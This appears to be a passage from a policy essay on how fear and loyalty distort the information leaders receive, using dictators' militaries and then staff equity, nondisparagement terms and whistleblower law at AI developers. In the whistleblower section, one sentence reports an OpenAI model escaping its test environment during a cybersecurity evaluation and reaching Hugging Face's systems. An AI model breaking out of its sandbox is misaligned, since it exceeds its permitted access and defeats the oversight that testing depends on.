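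Hitler and Stalin fit the theory less well. Both ran highly personal regimes, and some German officers had discussed deposing Hitler as early as 1938. He seems to have promoted able men because he underestimated the danger from them. Stalin had feared his generals enough to have many of them shot, and he relaxed his controls only when the Germans had reached the Volga. Talmadge allows that a grave foreign threat can override the fear of a coup, though only slowly and in part. But the theory is harder to test if it depends on what a ruler believes. Diem discouraged operations likely to bring heavy casualties because he wrongly thought that such casualties had caused the 1960 coup attempt. No outside measure of danger would have predicted that policy.

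The choice of methods may therefore matter more than the level of fear. Indoctrination, bribes and informers need not stop a ruler from picking good commanders, holding exercises or keeping a clear chain of command. This agrees with Narang and Talmadge's finding that armies lost more often when they excluded able officers, but not when they taught ideology. But the milder methods may protect the ruler less. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge accepted 250,000 marks from Hitler in 1942 and still listened to the men plotting against him. Not every ruler can use these methods, either. Indoctrination works best with a cause that officers already believe in, and Diem had no movement comparable to Ho Chi Minh's.

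*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, by contrast, argues that able officers stay loyal because the enemy threatens the whole elite. Soviet officers fighting Nazi Germany had strong reason to stand by Stalin, and many German officers dreaded a Soviet victory. But South Vietnam is a hard case for this argument. Its officers also faced a revolutionary enemy, and after 1975 the victors killed, imprisoned or "re-educated" many people from the Southern elite. By Paine's logic, Thieu should have wanted the most competent army he could get. American protection may have made defeat seem remote, but American combat troops had gone by 1973, and Thieu still interfered from Saigon in the final battles of 1975. A ruler can still distrust able officers even when a shared enemy gives them reason to be loyal.

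Revolutionary origins might explain North Vietnam's advantage, since a movement that wins power by fighting brings its own army with it. But Thaler (2023), in *Stumbling out of the Gates*, argues that most revolutionary regimes are weak at first, and that their mistakes depend on what happened to the old regime's forces. After Iran's revolution in 1979, much of the Shah's army survived, and the new rulers worked to prevent a coup while rebels and Iraq threatened them. In Thaler's account, they survived only because the Iraqi invaders hesitated. In Nicaragua, where the old army collapsed the same year, the Sandinistas prepared for foreign attack and let insurgencies take root. Both regimes later corrected their mistakes.

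Thaler built the theory from these two cases, so they cannot be used to test it, but it fits Vietnam well. Hanoi formed its first six regular divisions in 1955 by renaming units that had fought the French, and it had no colonial officers to fear. Its army had already gone through its weak early years during the war against the French. Diem inherited the army that had fought on the French side, whose chief had been a major in the French air force. The Bolsheviks had faced a similar problem in 1918, when they recruited former tsarist officers and appointed commissars to watch them.

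These explanations overlap, and four or five regimes are too few to separate their effects. The origin of the army and the strength of the party probably explain most of North Vietnam's success. They explain much less of Hitler's, because he took over a professional army whose skill owed much to training and traditions older than his regime.

### Does politics ruin armies?

In 1957 the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that an army fights best when politicians control it from outside and leave military matters to professionals. Talmadge's cases are strong evidence against this as a general rule. The German army had great independence in the First World War and little in the Second, and fought very well in both. Argentina's army answered to no civilians under the junta and still neglected its training. North Vietnam's leaders insisted on absolute party control, and their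 soldiers were more skilled than most of those in the South.

Armies suffer when rulers pass over good fighters, prevent training or divide command so that no general can direct a battle, and rulers tend to do these things when they fear their officers. Thieu showed that a ruler can reverse such choices in the middle of a war. In May 1972, after North Vietnam had captured a province, he dismissed the general who had failed both there and in Laos and gave the command to Truong. Truong appointed experienced staff officers, retrained the battered units and, with the support of thousands of American air strikes, helped to recapture the provincial capital in September. Thieu made this change only after a disaster, whereas Hanoi had promoted capable commanders from the start.

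## How do loyal subordinates mislead their leaders?

Rulers such as Thieu could correct their mistakes before they led to disaster if they heard about them sooner, but the officers who know the truth often owe the ruler their posts. At the end of 2000, Saddam Hussein learned that about seventy Republican Guard vehicles did not run and told his son Qusay to deal with it. Qusay provided money for repairs, and an inspector later found the vehicles in two rows, clean and freshly painted. At a second inspection, drivers tried to move the vehicles, but none would start. Qusay had already assured Saddam that they worked, so he ordered his staff not to tell Saddam that they did not.

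A former official told this story to American interviewers, and it appears in the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a US military study of how Saddam's regime saw the 2003 war. Kevin Woods's research team interviewed dozens of senior Iraqis and read thousands of captured documents. Qusay did not want to disappoint his father, and nothing in the story suggests that he was plotting against him.

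### How bad news disappears

When a ruler punishes someone for bringing bad news, other subordinates learn to hide it. In December 1995 Raad Hamdani, who later commanded a Republican Guard corps, told a conference of Iraq's military leaders that American technology was pulling further ahead. He proposed replacing Iraq's heavy armoured forces with light infantry that could fight a guerrilla war. Saddam grew angry and accused him of thinking like an American. By Hamdani's account, other speakers who had planned similar reports changed them. Two days later, air force officers were due to report that a lack of parts and training would finish their service by the end of 1996. Instead, they told Saddam that its capability would increase. Hamdani kept his career, but officers knew of worse cases, such as a brigadier general who spent over a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might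 be better than Iraq's.

Officers at each level may also play down the problems reported to them. Suppose that half of a division's 100 tanks are broken, and that officers at four successive levels each leave out a quarter of the faults they hear about. The top commander then hears that about 84 tanks work, though no officer has told a very large lie. An Iraqi air defence general described how this worked in practice: "One lied to the other from the first lieutenant up, until it reached Saddam."

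Having several security agencies report separately to the ruler helps only if their reports are independent. Each agency guards its own facts and knows what the ruler hopes to hear, so he may hear the same flattering answer from each and take it for confirmation. In 1996 Saddam forbade employees of different security organisations to communicate with one another without a direct order. He also limited what they could tell him. In 1990 he told advisers that he had stopped the intelligence services from drawing conclusions about America from the press, because "that is my specialty".

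After years of being misled, a ruler can't tell flattery from accurate reports. In December 2002, some Guard commanders resolved to tell Saddam how unready their forces were. His secretary warned them beforehand that they must make him happy, so they lied again. Saddam saw experienced generals who apparently agreed with him.

### Yes men who have nothing to fear

Subordinates may distort their reports even when nobody threatens them. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) shows how this can happen in an ordinary firm that pays people for good work. As the economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men* (Overcoming Bias), a boss wants to know a number that an employee can estimate more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee only by how close the employee's estimate comes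 to his own.

This works as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. His own finding is then his best guess at the boss's figure, so he works hard and reports honestly. Once he picks up a hint about the boss's opinion, he does better by moving his report towards it.

Suppose a ruler wants to know how many days a campaign will take. His own estimate is typically off by four days and his adviser's by three. The adviser calculates 20 days, then hears a rumour, typically off by five days, that the ruler expects 10. If the adviser wants to agree with the ruler, the report most likely to match is now 15. If he knows for certain that the ruler expects 10, he will report 10. An honest report of 20 would have led a sensible ruler to settle on about 16 days, because he would give the better estimate more weight. Hearing 10 from an expert instead makes him more confident in his own estimate.

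Larger rewards make employees work harder but also flatter their bosses more. Prendergast finds that firms may therefore do better without incentive pay, and that bosses are likely to keep more decisions for themselves. A dictator's adviser has stronger incentives than any firm could offer, because his career and perhaps his life depend on the ruler's opinion of him. He also rarely needs rumours to learn the ruler's views, because the ruler states them on television.

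The model assumes that the truth never comes out. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms full of yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, and that the real problem lies in governments, which get no such market signal. An army gets an equivalent signal from war or, in peacetime, from realistic exercises, but rulers who fear coups tend to restrict exercises.

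Subordinates can also mislead a leader without lying, by deceiving themselves. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models organisations whose members choose how to interpret and remember bad news because they dislike living with gloomy prospects. Denial can spread from the top, since a subordinate gains little by thinking about a danger that the leader will ignore anyway. The Guard commanders of December 2002 fit Prendergast's account better, because they knew the truth when they went in. Other Iraqis seem to have believed what they heard.

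### Iraq in 2003

International sanctions had left Iraq's forces short of spare parts and new equipment, and Saddam counted on his Military Industrialization Commission to make up for this with new weapons. Its annual report for 2002–2003 listed more than 170 research projects. One senior official alleged that its leaders accepted orders for weapons they knew Iraq could not build and then faked plans and designs to show progress. The navy waited three years for boats and missiles that never arrived. Saddam also gave money and cars to inventors who impressed him, and poorly paid university professors exaggerated their results to win these rewards. In late 2002 he ordered the commission to give a young hacker whatever he needed to infect American reconnaissance satellites with a virus.

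Saddam's appointments made honest advice less likely. In 2001 he put his son Qusay in charge of the Republican Guard, though Qusay's only military experience was a short stay at the Iranian front in 1984. He gave command of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the palaces, to a cousin, Barzan Abd al-Ghafur. The defence minister said Barzan was neither intelligent enough to threaten the regime nor brave enough to join someone else's plot. Barzan recalled feeling sick at the appointment, and he spent most of the 2003 war in hiding.

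The defence minister, Sultan Hashim, had commanded brigades, divisions and corps, and his colleagues considered him one of Iraq's best soldiers. But he sat silent at a planning meeting while more junior officers questioned Saddam's plan. A study that measured officers' ability, as Scharpf and Gläßel did with class rank in Argentina, would classify him as an able appointment, even though the regime got little use from his ability.

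Saddam's restrictions on contact between units had similar effects. The commander of the Guard's I Corps could not ask the friendly units on his flanks where they were, so he sent out his own scouts to find them. Hamdani made sure that every spy on his staff attended his meetings, including those he was not supposed to know about, in case one felt left out and reported a secret gathering. The commander of the al-Nida Division spoke to other commanders and trained his men much as he liked, which he explained by saying that he, unlike the others, came from Tikrit.

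After the uprisings of 1991, Saddam told his forces to secure the regime first, prepare for regional enemies second and defend against another American-led attack third. A few months before the American invasion of March 2003, two army corps took part in an exercise that assumed an attack by Iran. Even as American tanks crossed the border, Saddam most feared an internal revolt. He had expected France and Russia to prevent a war, and thought that if the Americans did invade, they would stop once they had taken casualties. Much of this was his own theory, built from the American withdrawal from Somalia and years of limited air strikes, and his ministers repeated it back to him.

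On 18 December 2002 the Guard's chief of staff presented a new plan to defend Baghdad with four rings around the city. On Saddam's order, all units would fall back together from one ring to the next, then fight to the death in the last. The plan took no account of the rivers and bridges around Baghdad. It also depended on close coordination between units that were afraid to talk to one another. When Hamdani objected, Qusay replied that Saddam had already signed it.

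False reports kept arriving during the war. The army's high command announced that the Al-Quds Army, a large militia Saddam had created to put down uprisings, had driven off attackers in the south, but the battle never happened. On the same day, a military adviser inspecting the militia's positions elsewhere found fewer than a tenth of the 30,000 men the local party leaders had promised him. The Americans had gone around most of the southern cities, which made the party's claims of victory easier to believe. Just as American troops were about to break through the Karbala Gap, south-west of Baghdad, Saddam decided that their advance was a feint and that the real attack would come from Jordan. A party militia commander who encountered an American tank in central Baghdad said he hadn't known there were any near the city.

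Many of the interviewees were prisoners with good reason to blame Saddam and one another. Hamdani supplied much of the best testimony, and it reflects well on him. The captured tapes and orders still support the general picture, because they record Saddam's commanders flattering him.

Honest reports might not have saved Saddam. Woods and his team think no plan available to Iraq could have changed the outcome. They also doubt that he would have used good information well, since he made his biggest decisions almost alone and sometimes after dreams. He had heard the truth at least once, in September 1990, when the army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, told him that Iraq would lose a war with the United States. Saddam ended the meeting before al-Khazraji had finished and later dismissed him. Part of the distortion therefore started with Saddam, who held firm opinions and made it clear that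 contradicting them was risky.

### Who planned Russia's invasion of Ukraine?

Much of what the public knows about Russia's planning comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2023), in *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*, report that the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, appears to have received orders in July 2021 to plan the occupation of Ukraine. The FSB's Fifth Service, which spies on former Soviet countries, expanded its Ukraine section from about two dozen people into a directorate of over 200 under Major General Igor Chumakov. That autumn, Russian agents in Ukraine began meeting their handlers on short holidays in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt. A small group of planners hoped to repeat the 2014 seizure of Crimea, when Ukrainian forces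 hardly resisted.

These details come largely from interviews with unnamed officials in Ukrainian agencies, who have an interest in making the FSB look sinister and foolish. Watling and his co-authors also used captured documents, and they checked many of their conclusions with agencies outside Ukraine.

The Fifth Service did collect real evidence through surveys it commissioned across Ukraine in February 2022. The Ukrainian authorities later showed the documents to two researchers, who described them in RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*.

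| Ukrainians who... | Share |
|---|---|
| Trusted the office of the president | 27% |
| Trusted parliament | 11% |
| Trusted political parties | 8% |
| Trusted the army | 68% |
| Thought the army could repel an invasion | 51% |
| Said they would not defend Ukraine | 40% |

The surveys could be used to argue that the state would collapse or that it would hold. People had little trust in politicians, but they trusted the army, and most had not said they would refuse to fight. The surveys also measured opinion in peacetime, before any bombing.

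The Fifth Service reportedly gave its superiors a more optimistic picture. Its officers had claimed that their agents would actively help Russia after an invasion, and Watling and colleagues describe "a systemic problem of overreporting one's successes". Its analysts reportedly assured Putin that Ukrainians would welcome a new government. No published document shows what Putin read, so nobody outside the Kremlin can say how much his subordinates misled him and how much he misled himself.

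Prendergast's model suggests that the optimism could have arisen without terror, because an order to plan an occupation is a strong hint about the boss's opinion. The new directorate had grown roughly tenfold because Putin apparently wanted to occupy Ukraine, and its officers had little reason to expect a reward for telling him that occupation was a bad idea.

Putin did hear at least one doubt about the invasion of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service (the SVR), asked him to delay it because the agencies needed more time, and Putin refused, according to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, which drew on RUSI's work. At a televised meeting on 21 February 2022, Naryshkin suggested giving the West one last chance to negotiate. Putin told him to speak plainly. With other officials and much of the country watching, Naryshkin stammered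 and ended up endorsing more than Putin had asked for.

### The first weeks

Russia planned to complete its invasion of Ukraine within ten days and annex the country by August, according to *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022). Russia's state news agency accidentally published an article that suggests an even shorter schedule, with Kyiv falling in two days, according to the Changing Character of War Centre's *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022).

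Secrecy helped the Russians at first. They misled Ukraine about the main direction of the attack, and north of Kyiv they outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one. But they had hidden the plan from their own officers, so units were not ready to carry it out. Many captured soldiers said they had believed they were on an exercise. Egypt's platoon commanders in 1973 had only six hours' notice of their attack, but they had rehearsed it many times. Iraq's 1980 invasion of Iran was closer to the Russian case. According to *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* (Bharadvaj and Woods, 2022), some Iraqi airmen thought they were preparing for an exercise until hours before the war, and loaded the wrong munitions and fuel.

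On 24 February 2022 Russian airborne troops landed at an airfield outside Kyiv, expecting ground forces to reach them quickly. In the first 48 hours the Russians struck about three-quarters of Ukraine's fixed defence sites, but Ukraine had moved most of its aircraft, air defences and ammunition. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that two Ukrainian artillery brigades did much to stop the advance on the capital. The Russians had no fallback plan, and by early April they had left the Kyiv region.

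Bharadvaj and Woods argue that Russia failed in Ukraine for the same reasons Iraq failed in 1980, in all four areas that Talmadge studies (promotion, training, command and information). They document the Iraqi side well but give little evidence about Russia and no example of a Russian officer who owed his post to loyalty. Of the four areas, information has the best support. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* also lists bad logistics, low combat readiness, Ukrainian resistance and Western aid, all of which can hurt an army that has no yes-men.

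### Did freer analysts do better?

Flattery may not explain Russia's mistake, because many analysts with no reason to flatter Putin made it too. In *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, published as the invasion began, RUSI's researchers wrote that Russia was capable of defeating Ukraine's armed forces. They were worried that so many Ukrainians disagreed with professional analysts about this. According to unnamed congressional sources, General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, had told members of Congress earlier that month that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

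Fear and flattery are not needed to explain why Russian planners overrated their army, but without them it is harder to explain what the planners expected to follow. The RUSI researchers called the occupation of a hostile country "a major gamble" and thought air attacks would probably make Ukrainians more determined. They noticed that, apart from Kyiv, the FSB had not planned occupation administrations west of the Dnieper, from where Ukrainians could keep up a long resistance. Russia's planners apparently left out how the plan could go wrong, which Western analysts were free to describe.

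Western governments also misjudged Iraq's weapons. In 2002 American intelligence intercepted a Guard commander ordering the words "nerve agents" removed from radio instructions. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented this to the United Nations as evidence that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons. Woods and his team conclude that Iraq was probably clearing out traces of old programmes to comply with the UN. After a decade of Iraqi deception, American analysts took the order as another attempt to deceive. Saddam had also encouraged suspicion by refusing to remove all doubt, because he thought Israel might attack if it knew he had no such weapons. Some senior Iraqis thought their country might still have the weapons, and one thought so partly because the CIA seemed so sure.

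Professional intelligence services can be badly wrong even without a dictator to please. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that politicians had not pressed analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons, but that the atmosphere had not encouraged scepticism, which is a mild form of Prendergast's problem. The American and Iraqi systems differed more clearly in whether mistakes were corrected. The American team that searched Iraq for stockpiles after the invasion told the government that had sent it, and then the public, that it had found none. Saddam's commanders were still reporting victories when American troops were in Baghdad. On the evidence of these cases, selecting for loyalty may delay the correction of mistakes more than it causes them.

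### What Russia corrected after 2022

Russia did correct some of its mistakes. In November 2022 Putin accepted a retreat from the city of Kherson. Sergei Surovikin, the general he had recently put in charge of the war, recommended it on television. In the summer of 2023 the minefields and trenches Surovikin had ordered helped stop a Ukrainian offensive. The army also learned to fit old bombs with wings so aircraft could release them from a safer distance. In 2024 Russian units began controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables, which Ukraine could not jam.

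Senior officers who passed on bad news fared worse. Major General Ivan Popov, whose army was holding the line in southern Ukraine, lost his command in July 2023. He said in a leaked voice message that he had complained about heavy losses and a shortage of equipment for locating Ukrainian artillery. In 2025 a court sentenced him to five years for fraud, a charge he denied. Valery Gerasimov was chief of the general staff when the invasion failed, but Putin gave him direct command of the war in January 2023 and kept him on after replacing the defence minister in 2024. Journalists citing unnamed sources reported in 2022 that Putin had detained Sergei Beseda, the head of the Fifth Service. If so, Beseda later returned to favour, because he represented Russia at talks with the United States in March 2025.

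False reports also continued. In November 2024 Russian military bloggers said the army had removed the commander of its southern forces after his subordinates falsely claimed to have captured villages near Siversk. Russian media called the change a routine rotation. In November 2025 Gerasimov told Putin that Russian troops had taken Kupiansk. Three weeks later President Zelensky filmed himself at the entrance to the city.

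Prendergast's model helps explain why Russia improved its drones faster than its battlefield reporting. A drone crew finds out within minutes whether it has hit the target, so its commander can judge it by results rather than flattery. News that a town has fallen passes through a series of officers who all want it to be true, and Putin cannot easily check it. Military bloggers are one of his few outside sources, but they have to be careful about what they say. Igor Girkin, a former FSB officer who criticised Putin's conduct of the war more harshly than most, received a four-year prison sentence in January 2024.

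## How do equity and nondisparagement terms hold staff at AI developers?

A company can usually only dismiss critics, sue them or withhold their money, whereas Russia sent its critic Igor Girkin to prison. At an AI developer, that money can run to millions of dollars. Staff receive much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or similar rights to the company's future profits. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers put departing employees' already earned equity at risk unless they promised never to disparage the company.

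### Vesting, share sales and clawbacks

A company usually grants equity all at once, but the equity vests, meaning the employee earns it, in instalments. OpenAI's schedule appears in the agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), the holding company for its staff equity. None of an employee's "units" vested in the first year, a quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly amounts over the next three years. Schedules like this are common in technology companies. They make it expensive to leave, and also to refuse an instruction, because a dismissed employee stops vesting on her last day.

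OpenAI was not listed on a stock market, and staff needed the company's consent to transfer their units to anyone. In practice they sold through tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy. The Aestas agreement let OpenAI set the timing and price of each sale, how many units staff could sell and who could take part. Some of this control had an ordinary purpose. US law can impose public reporting duties on a private company with too many owners, so the agreement blocked any transfer that would take the number of owners above 2,000. But OpenAI could also use its control to treat former staff worse than current staff.

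In a clawback, the company takes back equity that has already vested. A nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, and it goes further than a nondisclosure agreement, which protects secrets. A former employee who has signed only a nondisclosure agreement can still say she thinks the company is reckless, but a nondisparagement agreement may bar her from saying so even if she bases her opinion entirely on public facts.

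Suppose an engineer at OpenAI receives units worth $2 million, their price never changes, and she resigns after exactly three years. Under the company's vesting schedule, $500,000 vested on her first anniversary and about $41,700 vested each month for the next 24 months, for a total of $1.5 million. The table shows what she could lose under the exit papers of early 2024 and under the policy OpenAI adopted that May.

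| What she does | Loss under the old papers | Loss under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, signs and keeps quiet | $500,000 (unvested) | $500,000 |
| Leaves, signs and later criticises OpenAI | $500,000, and up to $1.5 million more if OpenAI proves a breach | $500,000 |
| Leaves and refuses to sign | $2 million | $500,000 |

She pays the $500,000 for leaving, whatever she says afterwards. Under the old papers, the other $1.5 million was the price of speaking freely.

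### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI (2024) told departing employees in an exit letter to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, but the release itself expired after seven days. An employee who signed received nothing beyond the units she had already earned. She gave up her right to sue over her employment and promised not to make disparaging statements that would harm OpenAI's reputation. She could show the terms only to her lawyer, her tax adviser and close family. If she broke these promises, OpenAI could recover the units and its legal costs. She could still give information to government agencies, but she waived any money she might receive from their investigations.

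Employees had little warning of the ban on criticism. The Aestas agreement mentioned only a general release of claims, which ordinarily means a promise not to sue. OpenAI put the ban in the release, which staff typically saw only when they left. The Aestas agreement also let the company cancel a former employee's units if it decided that there was "Cause", or that the person's continued membership would seriously harm it.

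Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its nondisparagement agreement with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an article arguing for stronger laws. Most others who left signed, according to Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. After one man declined to sign and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his equity units and told him instead that it could stop him from selling them.

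Piper's first report came out on 17 May 2024, three days after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling advanced AI. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published the Aestas agreement, which Altman had signed. He had therefore formally approved a power to cancel vested units, though he may not have read the clause, which is on page 51, or known how the company was using it.

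On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their nondisparagement promises, except mutual ones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised. The exit letter had carried his name as general counsel.

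Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back anyone's equity may well be true, and nobody has produced a counterexample. But most departing staff signed anyway, so the threat worked without the company carrying it out. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

A month later, in June 2024, OpenAI put current and former staff on equal terms in its share sales. In at least two earlier tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of units but former employees only $2 million, and leavers typically had to wait months longer, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). A former employee with $10 million would have needed five sales to cash out. Earlier sales had also penalised people who joined competitors, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI also dropped a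 provision that some feared would let it force current and former staff to sell their units back at any time. They would have received fair market value but missed all later growth. OpenAI's valuation rose from just over $80 billion in early 2024 to $730 billion in March 2026. If the engineer had kept her $1.5 million of units, they would now be worth about $13.5 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

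### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to make four commitments:

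- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by touching vested equity
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatures suggest how safe people felt giving their names. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former ones. The only current employee who signed by name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind.

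Some former OpenAI staff became more outspoken after the company released them from its nondisparagement terms. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2025). They were a small share of those who had left, so their openness is little evidence of why the rest stayed quiet. Some may have had no complaint, and others may have feared for their careers. The old terms had never silenced everyone. On the day of Piper's first report, while the exit papers were still in use, Leike publicly accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

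### Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

Some Google DeepMind employees in London have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave. The Washington Post reported this in November 2026 after reviewing a contract and interviewing two current employees, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that many had to sign it to get their jobs.

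Google replied that it does not enforce the ban against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. A spokesperson told the Post that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Staff also want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts. One, quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, said that if the clause is not enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

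Former DeepMind staff criticise Google openly, which supports the company's account. Several employees who had resigned or were considering it spoke to the BBC in October about Google's military contracts, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). A former researcher published an essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, accusing the company of giving the Pentagon its AI without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But it is not known whether the clause applied to that author, and a company can start enforcing an existing clause more easily than it can restore a deleted one. OpenAI's experience also shows that people may obey a term the company never uses.

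The clause puts less of an employee's money at risk than OpenAI's old terms did. Google's parent company is publicly traded, so staff can sell vested shares without permission, and the ban depends mainly on the fear of a lawsuit. British law also voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety, but it does not protect every criticism of an employer.

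Meta has enforced such a contract. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir about its executives. Meta persuaded an arbitrator that the book broke a nondisparagement contract, and the arbitrator barred Wynn-Williams from promoting it, although the publisher still could. The ban was still in force in late 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*). Wynn-Williams writes of rehearsing sentences before saying them. The book is not mainly about AI, and the case doesn't show what Meta's AI researchers sign, but it makes the fear at DeepMind easier to understand.

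Anthropic used nondisparagement terms in some severance agreements until 2024. That July, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the practice conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing the terms. Former staff who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. Severance pay is at least extra money for staying silent, whereas OpenAI had offered departing staff only what they had already earned. The public dispute at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concerns a dismissal.

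### Dismissals after safety objections

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on xAI's chatbot Grok, sued the company in a California court in June 2026. He claims that he repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety, and that he was fired in September 2025 just before he was due to present on the subject to the company's leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, adds that Kim worried about Grok inciting discrimination and spreading information about weapons of mass destruction. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, had not commented when that report appeared.

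Kim says in the complaint that Grok later compared itself to Hitler. If so, the worries were reasonable, but that doesn't show why xAI dismissed Kim. A court would want to know who made the decision, what they knew about the planned presentation and whether xAI had other grounds.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with it and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of silencing staff, but they concede that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the order of events fits retaliation but would look the same if an executive who often raised objections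 lost her job for an unrelated reason.

Dismissal stops vesting, whatever the reason. If the engineer in the earlier example objected to a launch and OpenAI dismissed her after three years, she would lose her salary and the same $500,000 as if she had resigned.

### Whistleblower law in California and Congress

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector workers. Federal protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only people who report that someone has broken the law, so a warning that a model is dangerous may not be protected. Sayidali and her co-authors give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and told the government, it is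 unclear whether the law would have protected them.

This may explain why Kim's lawsuit describes xAI's conduct as potentially illegal under rules on consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives. An engineer has a stronger claim by arguing that a chatbot was unlawful than by arguing only that it was unsafe.

California's law for AI developers, SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January, too late to cover Kim's dismissal. It protects employees responsible for handling the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law would do little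 for someone who objects that a product may harm individual children, and it does not protect employees who go to a newspaper.

Bills in Congress would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law. That is a much lower threshold than California's. The bill would also stop companies from making staff agree in advance to settle whistleblower disputes in private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Congress had enacted none of these by late August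 2026.

Even the strongest of these proposals deals mainly with retaliation for reporting a danger, but Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman in 2024 about the threat to vested equity (Warren and Trahan, 2024), but press coverage and staff anger ended the threat, six days after the first report.

### What do these terms achieve?

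Nondisparagement terms discourage staff from criticizing the company, and vesting encourages them to stay, but neither is much evidence that they are devoted to their leaders. Several people who had worked under OpenAI's terms criticized the company as soon as they could do so safely, as one would expect if they had kept quiet for the money. Threats work better for a company than for a dictator facing a successful plot, because a company normally survives criticism and can still cancel its critics' equity units.

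For reasons unrelated to loyalty, AI developers need to keep model weights, unpublished methods and unrepaired security flaws from competitors and criminals, and the "Right to Warn" signatories accepted this. But nondisclosure terms already protect these secrets. OpenAI's release contained a long confidentiality clause and a separate ban on disparagement, so the ban added little protection for secrets and mainly suppressed criticism.

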